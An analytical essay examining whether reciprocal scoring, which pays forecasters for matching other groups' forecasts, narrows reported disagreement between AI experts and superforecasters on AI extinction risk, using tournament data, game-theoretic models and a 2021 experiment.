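# Does paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts shrink disagreement on AI extinction risk?

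## Paying for forecasts that no outcome can settle

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on future events, and the organizers reward those whose probabilities come closest to what happens. The format works well for questions that close within a year or two, such as those about elections, economic output or the course of an epidemic. Researchers call generalists with top records on these short-run questions superforecasters.

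In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, used the format for forecasts of human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October with 169 participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were superforecasters, and others were domain experts whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of a risk area such as AI. AI extinction meant that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. The median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* cites *The Economist* for these figures.

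Tournaments normally settle disagreements like this by waiting for the outcome and paying whoever was right. That is impossible for extinction, so some researchers have proposed paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts instead. This might improve the forecasts, but it might also pull high and low estimates toward the middle without anyone having learned anything.

### The Brier score, and why extinction defeats it

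The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out a version in which the penalty is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

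Suppose a forecaster believes an event next month has a 3% chance of happening. If she says 3%, her penalty is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 if the event doesn't happen and 2 × 0.97² = 1.8818 if it does. Weighting these by her own probabilities of 97% and 3%, she expects a penalty of 0.0582. Her expected penalty rises to 0.068 if she says 10% to sound prudent, and to 0.06 if she rounds down to zero. A payment rule is called a proper scoring rule if, as here, a forecaster always minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is.

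Paying for accuracy requires an outcome that somebody observes and a payment that arrives whatever the outcome. In practice, a question about 2100 fails the first requirement, because many of the people who answered it in 2022 will be dead by then and the rest have little reason to care about a prize 78 years away. The delay may also change how people think. Karger and his co-authors point to Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs" (forecasters wedded to one big theory) who made five-year forecasts in their own field, which Tetlock attributed to slow feedback. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that XPT participants may have searched for confirming evidence as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded.

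The second failure is worse because waiting doesn't fix it. Suppose a well-funded trust promised to settle everyone's Brier scores in 2100. It could pay only if humanity had survived, and in that case the penalty for having given extinction a probability of q is 2q², which is smallest at q = 0. A forecaster who wanted the money would say zero regardless of what she believed. So a Brier contract on extinction is not only slow to settle but also no longer a proper scoring rule. After an AI catastrophe, which the XPT defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, there could still be people to pay and people to pay them, so the main obstacle is the long wait for settlement.

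Even if outcomes were available, a smaller problem would remain, because the Brier score is barely affected by differences between low probabilities. A forecaster who believes 3% but says 0.38% raises her expected penalty by only about 2%. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score, ln(f), for existential risk. Under that rule, the same misreport worsens her expected score by about 27%, and anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a better incentive to think about rare events, but like the Brier score, it requires a known outcome.

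### Reciprocal scoring

If the outcome is missing, something else has to stand in for it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the forecasts of other good forecasters. The procedure is short:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same question.
3. The organiser finds the median of each group, the middle value when the answers stand in order.
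4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between his or her number and the *other* group's median.

If the five members of one group answer 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 10%, their median is 1%. Someone in the other group who predicted a median of 1.5% is off by half a percentage point, and someone who predicted 3% is off by two, so the second person's squared error is sixteen times as large. The organiser can calculate these errors on the day the forecasts close.

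Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives an intuition for why paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts might produce accurate answers. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. Whether they would converge on it in practice depends on whether some demanding assumptions of a game-theoretic model hold.

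Karger, Monrad and colleagues trace the idea of predicting one's peers to Keynes's beauty contest of 1936, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, and to a large later literature on eliciting beliefs that nobody can check. Their change was to have participants predict people who have already shown that they forecast well, in the hope that those people's forecasts will be close to the truth. But Keynes's example was a warning about what happens when everyone tries to guess everyone else's guess, and it isn't obvious that careful recruitment removes the problem.

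The 2021 paper was mostly about policy, with existential risk as one of several further uses. One policy question was how many lives a mask mandate would save. Ordinary tournaments can't score answers to that question, because a government either imposes the mandate or doesn't, and nobody can observe deaths in both cases. Asking for expected deaths with and without a mandate doesn't isolate its effect, because forecasters who think that governments impose mandates when a pandemic is bad will predict more deaths with one, even if they are sure that masks help. Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser can ask directly about the effect of imposing the mandate immediately, and pay forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' answers.

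The 2022 paper made existential risk the main focus. It calls scores against real outcomes the gold standard and scores against other forecasters a silver standard, which it says researchers should treat warily as an imperfect proxy. The main hoped-for benefit was speed, since teams could learn "in days, not decades" how well they had predicted another team's 25-year forecasts. The paper also says accuracy should decline more slowly over long horizons when forecasters face this kind of early check, though it acknowledges that its curves showing this are guesswork.

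They also hoped intersubjective scores would cut noise, including random variation between forecasters at a given time. For policy questions, they counted a tournament as successful if the teams converged on consistent rankings. But they conceded in the same paper that convergence between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions.

So some narrowing was part of the plan from the start. That is reasonable if forecasters differ because some were careless or unlucky in what they read, but much less so if they differ because they hold two worked-out views of how AI will develop. A prize for closeness to a median gives them the same incentive to converge in both cases.

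Forecasters' incentives also depend on how many numbers the organiser asks for. In the 2021 design, a forecaster gives one number, which is both their forecast and their bid for the prize. Someone who believes 3% but expects the other group's median to be 0.5% has to choose between reporting their own belief and trying to win the prize. The 2022 paper proposes "shadowing", which pairs every question about the world with a question about what the other team will say. The same person can then give 3% as their own forecast and 0.5% as their peer forecast, without the honest first answer reducing their reward for the second. The XPT also collected both kinds of forecast. A person's intersubjective accuracy is how close their peer forecasts come to what the groups actually said.

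### Four things "compression" could mean

Someone who complains that peer payment compresses disagreement might have any of four things in mind, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest way this can happen is shading, where forecasters move their reports toward the forecast they are paid to match. Suppose Ann believes the risk is 0.4%, Ben believes it is 3%, and both expect a median near 1%. If they are paid to match the median, Ann might report 0.7% and Ben 2%. This is compression in the strict sense, a narrowing of the spread of reported probabilities that does not come from people changing their beliefs. There is some direct evidence that forecasters shade. After a policy tournament with reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked participants anonymously whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they always had and seven (37%) said they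 sometimes reported something else. Those seven estimated the average difference at 15%. But the sample is tiny, the figure relies on self-report, and the questions were about COVID-19 deaths, on which forecasters may have been less split into camps and so had less reason to shade.

Ben might instead read Ann's reasons and come to believe 2%. The published numbers would look the same as if he had shaded his forecast, but his would now be what he believes. Payment can encourage this kind of change, since predicting another group well usually requires learning why its members think as they do. Distinguishing it from shading requires evidence about beliefs from outside the paid question, such as a separate forecast of one's own or a comparison with similar people who weren't paid to match.

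Analysts can also change the headline figure after the tournament by giving more weight to participants with high intersubjective accuracy. Ann's and Ben's forecasts stay the same, but one counts for more. In the XPT, this would lower the figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This weighting is hard to defend unless skill at predicting people goes along with skill at predicting the world in 2100.

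Finally, a median doesn't show how widely forecasts are spread, whether or not the forecasters were paid. Five forecasters who say 0.3%, 0.35%, 0.4%, 0.45% and 0.5% have a median of 0.4%, and so do five who say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 0.4% in the first group and about 5% in the second, and a government would presumably want to know which group it was hearing from. Reciprocal scoring adds a little to this problem because it doesn't reward forecasters for knowing how divided the other group is. Karger and colleagues chose the median over the mean so that a few outliers could not sway the results. That is sensible for temperatures and oil prices, but in the debate over extinction, the outliers may be the people whose views are in dispute.

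### Measuring a gap between small probabilities

Whether a disagreement shrank depends on how its size is measured, and the obvious measures conflict for small probabilities. Forecasts of 3% and 0.38% differ by 2.6 percentage points, or by a factor of 7.9. A third measure is the log-odds gap, the difference between the two sides' values of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability and ln(p/(1 − p)) is the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.69 means that one side's odds are double the other's, and a gap of 2.3 means that they are ten times as large.

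The table applies all three measures to median forecasts from the XPT. The AI figures are those Digital Watch reproduces. The nuclear figures come from a reader's comment beneath the institute's announcement, so they may be a little less reliable.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 1.85 |
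| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 2.01 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagree nearly four times as much about AI catastrophe as about AI extinction, but by ratio or log-odds they disagree more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI, specifying that it meant in percentage points, and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction, the AI gap is more than five times the nuclear gap in percentage points, but the two gaps are almost equal in log-odds. Much of the apparent agreement about nuclear extinction comes from both groups giving very small probabilities.

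Ratios work nearly as well as log-odds only when every probability is small, and some people's estimates of AI risk are large. A dispute between 50% and 90% has a ratio of only 1.8, but its log-odds gap of 2.2 is larger than any in the table. Ratios also depend on the wording of the question. If it asks about survival instead of extinction, 3% against 0.38% becomes 97% against 99.62%, and the ratio falls to 1.03 while the log-odds gap stays at 2.09.

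Percentage points are still the right measure for a cost-benefit calculation, because expected deaths scale with them. For that purpose, the 2.6-point gap on AI extinction matters more than the half-point gap on nuclear war. But points can mislead about which group moved more. If both groups ended up at 1% on AI extinction, the experts would have covered about three quarters of the distance in points, and they would seem to have given way. In log-odds, they would have covered 53% of it and the superforecasters 47%.

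## What theory predicts when forecasters are paid to match others

Karger and colleagues supported their 2021 proposal with a game-theoretic model in which forecasters still report honestly when offered a prize for matching others. That result depends on what the model assumes forecasters know before they start their research. If they start with a common view of the question, as people who have read the same surveys and arguments about AI probably do, the same model predicts that the prize will draw their reported forecasts closer together.

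### The 2021 model

An organiser wants to know some number θ, such as how many people a disease will kill. Each forecaster chooses how much effort e to put into research and gets back a private signal, which is a noisy estimate of θ. The signals are right on average and independent of each other, and their variance is 1/e, so more effort gives a more precise signal. The forecaster then submits a forecast f, and her utility is

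U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of all the forecasts and C(e) is the cost of the research. The parameter α measures how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for being close to everyone else. (The actual tournaments use the median instead of the average.)

Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimate of θ and her estimate of f̄, with weights α/(α+π) and π/(α+π). The paper prints the weights as α and π, without dividing by their sum. If α and π were both 1, a forecaster who expected 100 deaths and thought everyone else would say 100 would report 200 under the printed formula. This looks like a slip, and correcting it doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

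Because other people's signals are unbiased too, Karger and colleagues take a forecaster's best guess of f̄ to be her own signal. The two terms in the weighted average are then equal, so she reports her signal whatever the size of the prize, and a bigger prize only makes her work harder.

She expects the others to land where she did because, as a footnote explains, the model gives θ a flat prior, meaning that before anyone does research, every value is equally likely. Under a flat prior, a forecaster with a high signal has no reason to suspect that it is unusually high, so she always expects to be in the middle of the group. Forecasters of AI extinction are rarely in this position. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, for example, generally knows that most other forecasters put it lower.

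### Adding a shared starting point

Suppose instead that all the forecasters share a prior centred on μ, perhaps the figure from a well-known survey. An honest forecaster moves her forecast a fraction k of the way from μ towards her signal, where k is larger the more precise the signal is relative to the prior. Let r = π/(α+π) be the share of her motivation that comes from matching.

If everyone else reports μ + b(signal − μ) for some fraction b, the average report will be μ + b(θ − μ). Our forecaster doesn't know θ, but she expects it to lie a fraction k of the way to her signal, so she expects the average report to be μ + bk(signal − μ). Combining this with her own estimate, using weights r and 1 − r, gives a report that moves (1 − r)k + rbk of the way. In equilibrium this has to equal b, which gives

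b = (1 − r)k / (1 − rk).

With k = 0.5, an honest forecaster moves halfway to her signal. A forecaster paid to match others moves a third of the way if r = 0.5 and 9% of the way if r = 0.9. If k = 1, the flat-prior case, b is also 1 and the result is the paper's honest equilibrium.

As an example of the effect on small probabilities, let θ and μ be log-odds and the shared starting point be 1%. One forecaster's evidence alone points to 10%, and another's alone points to 0.1%. Both have k = 0.5.

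| Share of motivation from matching (r) | Weight on the signal (b) | Report after a 10% signal | Report after a 0.1% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.50 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.2% | 0.81% |

Their beliefs differ by a factor of ten in every row, but the rows vary in how much of that difference a reader of the tournament would see.

Each forecaster moves her report further toward the starting estimate of 1% because she expects the others to move theirs. The forecaster who believes 3.2% expects the others to believe about 1.8% on average, since they also started at 1% and probably got less alarming signals. With r = 0.5, she would therefore cut the weight on her signal from 0.5 to 0.375 even if everyone else reported honestly. But the others will do the same, which brings the average report she expects closer to 1% and cuts her weight to 0.344.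 Repeating this reasoning lowers the weight until it settles at 0.333.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a beauty contest in which players want to be close both to the truth and to each other. Each player sees a common public signal and a private one. Morris and Shin derived the same weight on private information as here, with the public signal in place of the shared prior, and proved that the equilibrium is unique. They also emphasised that players "overreact" to public information without any irrationality or wishful thinking, because the public signal is a better guide to other people's answers than a private one.

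Karger and colleagues took their framework, including the flat prior, from Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012). Myatt and Wallace's earlier paper, *On the Sources and Value of Information* (2008), explains that a flat prior doesn't make their model less general, because any real prior can be added as another signal. A signal that everybody sees is one whose errors are perfectly correlated across players. But the 2021 reciprocal-scoring model has only one kind of signal, which is independent for each forecaster, so it can't represent the shared information that causes the compression.

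The prediction that larger prizes lead to more research also depends on the flat prior. In the model, a prize multiplies the value of a slightly more precise signal by (1 − r)/(1 − rk)², holding the amount of research fixed. With k = 1 and r = 0.5, the factor is 2, so the prize doubles the incentive to do research. With k = 0.5, the factor is 0.89 at r = 0.5 and 0.33 at r = 0.9, so the prize reduces the incentive, because forecasters who barely use their research in their reports have little reason to do it well. Morris and Shin similarly say in their closing discussion that the coordination motive lowers the value of private information and hence the incentive to acquire it.

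A matching prize may also affect what people study. In the 2012 model, players attend to the clearest sources, even if those sources aren't very accurate. *Clarity trumps content* (Banerjee, Qu and Zhao) tested a version of this with two equally informative sources, one easy to understand but imprecise and the other precise but hard to understand. Subjects neglected the harder source even more than the theory predicted. If this carries over to AI risk, forecasters might spend their time on headline survey numbers and neglect long technical arguments that other people are likely to interpret differently.

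Even if the organiser only wants a good group median, the prize pushes reports in the wrong direction. When many people's reports are averaged, their private errors tend to cancel, but an error in the shared starting point remains. Morris and Shin show that someone who wants an accurate average would therefore like each person to put more weight on private information than an honest individual would. For twelve forecasters with k = 0.5, the best weight is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for honest reporting and 0.33 under the prize when r = 0.5. The 0.92 is an upper limit because it assumes that private errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who work in the same field.

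### Two groups that know they disagree

The shared-prior model describes people who started with the same beliefs and then saw different evidence. It may not fit the dispute between AI experts and superforecasters, because each group may understand what the other believes and why, and still be unconvinced.

Suppose that the experts believe 3%, the superforecasters believe 0.38%, and both groups know this. The organiser pays each group to match the other, and everyone's losses are quadratic in log-odds. If x₁ and x₂ are the two beliefs in log-odds, the experts report f₁ = (1 − r)x₁ + rf₂ and the superforecasters report f₂ = (1 − r)x₂ + rf₁. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

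f₁ − f₂ = (x₁ − x₂) × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

| r | Experts report | Superforecasters report | Share of the log-odds gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.38% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.58% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.76% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 5% |

Even at r = 0.25, when forecasters care three times as much about the truth as about the prize, 40% of the gap disappears without anyone learning anything or changing their mind. At r = 0.5, groups whose beliefs differ by a factor of eight would report forecasts that differ by a factor of two. A reader couldn't correct for this, because r depends on α, and nobody observes how much forecasters care about the truth. The same reported gap could equally come from groups that report honestly and whose beliefs differ by a factor of two.

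The result depends on who responds to the prize. If the experts ignore it and only the superforecasters shade their forecasts toward the other group's, then at r = 0.5 the experts stay at 3% and the superforecasters move up to about 1.1%. The tournament would seem to show the sceptics changing their minds, when they had only cared more about the money. Myatt and Wallace (2019), in *Information acquisition and use by networked players*, study the general version of this problem, in which each player wants to match some people more than others.

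Mixing the groups doesn't solve the problem either. If the organiser randomly assigns experts and superforecasters to two teams, both teams will have about the same median. Everyone then shades toward that median, which hardly moves, while each person's distance from it in log-odds is multiplied by 1 − r. With a median of 1% and r = 0.5, someone who believes 20% reports 4.8%, and someone who believes 0.1% reports 0.32%. A reader who saw only the median would miss the loss of most of the extreme forecasts.

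These numbers are only illustrative, because no one has measured r in a tournament on existential risk and there is no strong reason to think that people's concern for truth is quadratic in log-odds. If losses were quadratic in raw probabilities, r = 0.5 would give reports of 2.1% and 1.3%, and the superforecasters' figure would rise much more in relative terms.

The model also applies only when a forecaster's own forecast earns the prize, as in the 2021 design. Under shadowing, if the organiser pays for matching only on the separate forecast of peers' answers, forecasters have no direct incentive to move their own forecasts toward those of others. Whether the model describes the XPT therefore depends on which forecast the organisers paid for.

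Even when people give their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, their own forecasts could still move toward the others', though less strongly. People may feel silly writing down 20% next to a prediction that everyone else will say 1%, and studying the other side can change their minds. This arrangement also doesn't reward people's own forecasts, so the organiser has to rely on pride or curiosity to get careful answers.

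In the shared-prior example, the person who believes 3.2% should predict that others believe about 1.8%, and the person who believes 0.32% should predict about 0.56%. So honest peer forecasts will be closer together than the beliefs behind them. Someone who mistook peer forecasts for beliefs would see this as compression, but it isn't compression in the sense used here.

### Many equilibria, and what people can agree on

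The model has a single equilibrium as long as forecasters care at least a little about the truth. If they care only about the prize, it can have many. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They share a large prize if all three answers match and get nothing otherwise.

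All three forecasters saying 0 is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose the prize. The same is true if all three say 100 million or all three say 500 million. The organiser wants the answer that serious work would produce, which is 500 million, but she can't ask for that number because she doesn't know it.

The paper solves this by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody like her is taking part, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Saying 500 million is then the only way to win, even if there are a million forecasters and nobody knows which one is diligent.

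The argument that removes the bad equilibria assumes that serious work leads to a single answer. On AI extinction, suppose Anna models the question carefully and gets 3%, while Bob models it just as carefully and gets 0.4%. Charlie no longer knows what to say, even if he knows that a diligent forecaster is taking part. He might side with whichever of them he thinks is more stubborn, or pick a number that all three have seen in the news. The assumption therefore rules out the kind of disagreement that the tournament was supposed to examine.

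*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies matching schemes in which two players answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. These schemes always have an equilibrium in which both players report the right answer given their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. They don't report private knowledge beyond that. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player might not know what a woodcock is.

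When r reaches 1, forecasters have no concern for truth, and the formula for b puts zero weight on private information, so everyone reports the shared prior. For AI extinction, the common knowledge probably consists of published medians and a few famous arguments. A forecaster with a good but obscure reason to believe 10% would not use that reason in their forecast.

In an extreme example from Waggoner and Chen, two players have to name a hidden shape, and each gets paid if their answers agree. The shape has a 40% chance of being a star, a 35% chance of being one kind of triangle, and a 25% chance of being another kind. Player 1 can tell stars from triangles but can't tell the two kinds of triangle apart. Player 2 recognises the rarer triangle but can't tell the more common one from the star, so if she answers honestly, she says "star" in both cases.

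When player 1 sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance that it is the more common kind, in which case player 2 will say "star". So player 1 says "star" too. Since player 1 now says "star" every time, player 2 should do the same. As a result, both players say "star" when the rarer kind of triangle comes up, even though both are certain that it is a triangle.

Waggoner and Chen prove that without a known outcome, no payment rule can guarantee that players reveal more than common knowledge unless the designer assumes something about how their information is related. They also show that equilibria in which nobody reveals anything are practically unavoidable. These limits apply to other payment rules as well as reciprocal scoring, so its success has to depend on the participants and what they know. The necessary conditions may hold for oil prices and fail for AI.

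The guarantees in this literature also depend on a common prior, meaning that players' beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. If AI experts and superforecasters would still disagree after pooling all their evidence, they have no single "right answer given common knowledge" to report.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules of this type and describes reciprocal scoring as output agreement in groups. He thinks the group version is better than plain matching because a group's median tends to be more accurate than one person's answer, so someone with private information has more reason to expect the target to reflect it. He also mentions a psychological exception to the common-knowledge result. People often overestimate how many others share their views, and a forecaster who wrongly thinks most of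 the other group agrees with her will report her own belief while trying to match them. This would keep reports honest in many settings, but it's less likely to help where the groups have already seen each other's numbers.

### The paper's four worries

Karger and colleagues accept that their method isn't "knave-proof". They discuss four ways forecasters could depart from honest, careful reporting and propose a remedy for each. Most of the remedies are sensible when participants broadly agree on how to approach a question, but some fail when the groups disagree fundamentally.

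**Expected bias.** A forecaster who thinks others are too optimistic about pandemics will lower her own estimate of the risk to match theirs. The paper's remedy is to recruit people with strong track records, so that forecasters no longer gain by assuming the others are biased. This is the weakest of the four remedies on questions about AI extinction. The track records come from short-run questions, and an AI researcher can accept that superforecasters are excellent at predicting elections but still think they underrate a technology with no precedent. A superforecaster can respect the researcher's technical knowledge but think that people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Each side expects the other to be biased on this topic, so each has a reason to move its reported forecasts toward the other's.

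**Private information.** Suppose a forecaster has read a relevant article in a language that few people know. If she doubts that the other team has seen it, she will ignore it in her report. The paper recommends large teams that share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

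However, the calculation leaves out that the person who found the article has to persuade roughly half of her team before the median moves. This omission matters little for a plain fact, such as a death count in a foreign report, but it matters a lot for an argument about whether advanced AI would resist being switched off. The whole team may have already read that argument and most of them rejected it, in which case more members and better communication wouldn't help. Their reactions also wouldn't be independent, since people who share an outlook tend to accept and reject the same arguments.

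Forecasters might not bother to do the research. The suggested countermeasures are to choose people who value their reputation for rigour, require visible contributions to team discussions, and have outside judges award prizes for the best written reasons. These should work about as well when the groups disagree, provided both sides consider the judges fair. But forecasters may work hard at the wrong task, because the prize for matching forecasts rewards studying the other group's opinions as much as it rewards studying AI.

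Two friends on opposite teams could collude by agreeing on their answers in advance. The paper suggests keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and using more than two teams or scoring each person against randomly chosen members of other teams. Principled disagreement doesn't weaken these safeguards, and might even make secret deals between the camps less likely. But people can also coordinate without communicating, which anonymity doesn't prevent. If everyone has seen the same published median, they can all report something close to it.

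When forecasters are scored on their squared distance from a randomly chosen person's answer, their best answer is the group's mean rather than its median. The difference matters for small probabilities. In the group described earlier, whose answers ran from 0.01% to 20%, switching to this remedy would raise the best answer from 0.4% to about 5% even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

### Why errors near zero cost almost nothing

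The strength of the incentive to match also depends on the scale on which the organiser measures distance. Suppose the organiser pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median, with probabilities written as fractions. If the median is 50%, a forecaster who says 60% loses $1. If the median is 0.38%, a forecaster who says 3% loses 7 cents, despite being off by a factor of eight. One who says 0.01% is off by a factor of 38 and loses about a seventh of a cent.

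So a forecaster who wants to maximise her earnings should spend her time on questions with answers near the middle of the scale and more or less guess the rest. The rule also gives odd answers when she is unsure about the other group. If she thinks their median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, she maximises her expected payment by reporting 2.55%, which is about 25 times the lower figure and half the higher one. If the organiser measured distance in log-odds instead, her best report would be about 0.7%.

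One advantage of a weak incentive to match is that it causes little compression. Near a probability p, squared distance in probability is roughly (p(1 − p))² times squared distance in log-odds, and this factor is about 640 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. If forecasters measure their own errors in log-odds, a prize that produced r = 0.5 on a 50% question would produce an r below 0.002 on a 1% question, and the gap between 3% and 0.38% would hardly change. But if they measure their own errors in percentage points too, the motives to match and to be accurate weaken together, and r stays the same.

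These figures assume a prize that falls in proportion to squared distance, as in the paper's formal model. A footnote by Karger and colleagues instead describes the actual prize as inversely proportional to squared distance, which, taken literally, is a different rule. Under that rule, halving the distance from the median would quadruple the prize at any scale, so tail errors would be expensive. But the prize would also grow without limit as a forecaster approached the median, so she would do better to report the value she thinks most likely than the average she expects.

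An organiser who wants people to think hard about tail risks could measure distance in log-odds, which would penalise the gap between 3% and 0.38% as much as the gap between 50% and 89%. If forecasters give only one number per question, this would also restore the full pull shown in the two-group table. Asking them separately for their own forecast and their prediction of their peers' forecasts avoids that trade-off, because the organiser can then reward precise peer predictions as strongly as she likes.

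## Experiments on paying forecasters to predict others' forecasts

How much a matching prize distorts forecasts depends on facts that theory can't settle, such as how much forecasters care about the truth and how well they can guess the other group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues ran two studies of reciprocal scoring for their 2021 paper. In the first, a randomised experiment on accuracy, reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for correct answers. In the second, two teams of proven forecasters reached similar conclusions about COVID-19 policy without talking to each other. Neither study was designed to test whether the payment hides disagreement, but both provide some evidence.

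### Study 1: matching a panel of superforecasters

On 4 and 5 June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June. Five were counts of COVID-19 cases, deaths or vaccinations. The others were the price of oil, the S&P 500 share index, the temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284 of the 1,479 who finished the survey.

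Participants received a $5 fee and could win one of five $100 bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions, which differed in how the winners were chosen. In the control condition, the researchers chose winners by lottery, regardless of accuracy. In the Brier condition, the bonuses went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal condition, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for a prize for the best Brier scores.

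The main measure of error was the squared distance between a participant's middle value and the outcome. The researchers rescaled it so that the control group had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Lower numbers mean smaller errors. A second measure used all five values. The table gives the median participant's result in each group.

| Condition | People | Error, middle value | Error, all five values | Minutes on survey | Sources per question |
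|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 | 2.0 |

On the main measure, the Brier and reciprocal groups were nearly identical (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group did better than the control group (p = 0.001). A smaller study by the same researchers a year earlier also found no significant difference between the two scoring methods. The averages are slightly less conclusive. They were −0.18 for the Brier group and −0.12 for the reciprocal group, a difference of 0.06 with a margin of error of about ±0.13, so reciprocal scoring could be somewhat worse even though this experiment found no significant difference.

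The reciprocal group spent about as much time and consulted about as many sources as the Brier group. In the equilibrium model, a prize for matching others' forecasts can lead people with a shared prior to put in less effort, but there was no sign of that here.

On the second measure, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03), but the measure is questionable because it rewards false precision. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five values and the outcome. In the paper's example, the temperature is 75 degrees and a forecaster answered 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, for a total of 1,125. Someone who answered 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 would have the same middle value and a total of 135, even though the outcome fell outside her range. On eight of the ten questions, the reciprocal group's median answers covered a wider range than the Brier group's, and on the other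 two the ranges were equal. That could account for much of the difference.

### What Study 1 can say about compression

Forecasters can adjust their answers toward another group's only if they have some idea of what that group thinks. An AI researcher who knows that superforecasters give low probabilities of extinction can move toward them. Someone on Prolific is unlikely to know what superforecasters think about vaccinations in India, and the results suggest that the participants never worked it out. On seven of the ten questions, the reciprocal group's median was further from the superforecasters' median than the Brier group's was, even though only the reciprocal group could win money by being close. For new COVID-19 cases in New York, the superforecasters' median was 165, the Brier group's was 217, and the reciprocal group's was 243, the same as the control group's.

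The participants were probably just trying to be accurate. The instructions encouraged this by saying that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. They also said that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching each other, which conflicts with the paper's account of a Brier prize. This might have led a strategic participant to predict what others would guess, but there's little sign that many did.

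Lehmann calls it the "intimidation method" when researchers tell people that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the payment rule, and he finds that it works well. In one experiment he describes, by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who really had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings, while people who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%. When the researchers assured a hypothetical group that truthful answers paid best, the figure fell to 47%. Study 1 explained its scoring rule but also gave a similar assurance, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

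Lehmann's main criticism of Study 1 is that participants were predicting the answers of much better forecasters. They may have expected the panel's answer to be close to the truth and better than their own guess, which would have given them a strong reason to report honestly. He doubts that the result would carry over to groups of similar skill, or to experts who have information that the other group probably lacks. Both doubts apply to the dispute over AI extinction, since many AI experts and superforecasters presumably don't consider the other group more reliable.

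Karger and colleagues don't report how widely individual forecasts varied in each condition, the most important figure for measuring compression. The variation in errors gives an indirect clue. If members of the reciprocal group had bunched together, their errors would have been similar, but the standard deviation of their errors was 1.01, compared with 0.94 in the Brier group and 1.00 in the control group. This evidence against bunching is weak because a few wild forecasts can dominate the standard deviation of squared errors.

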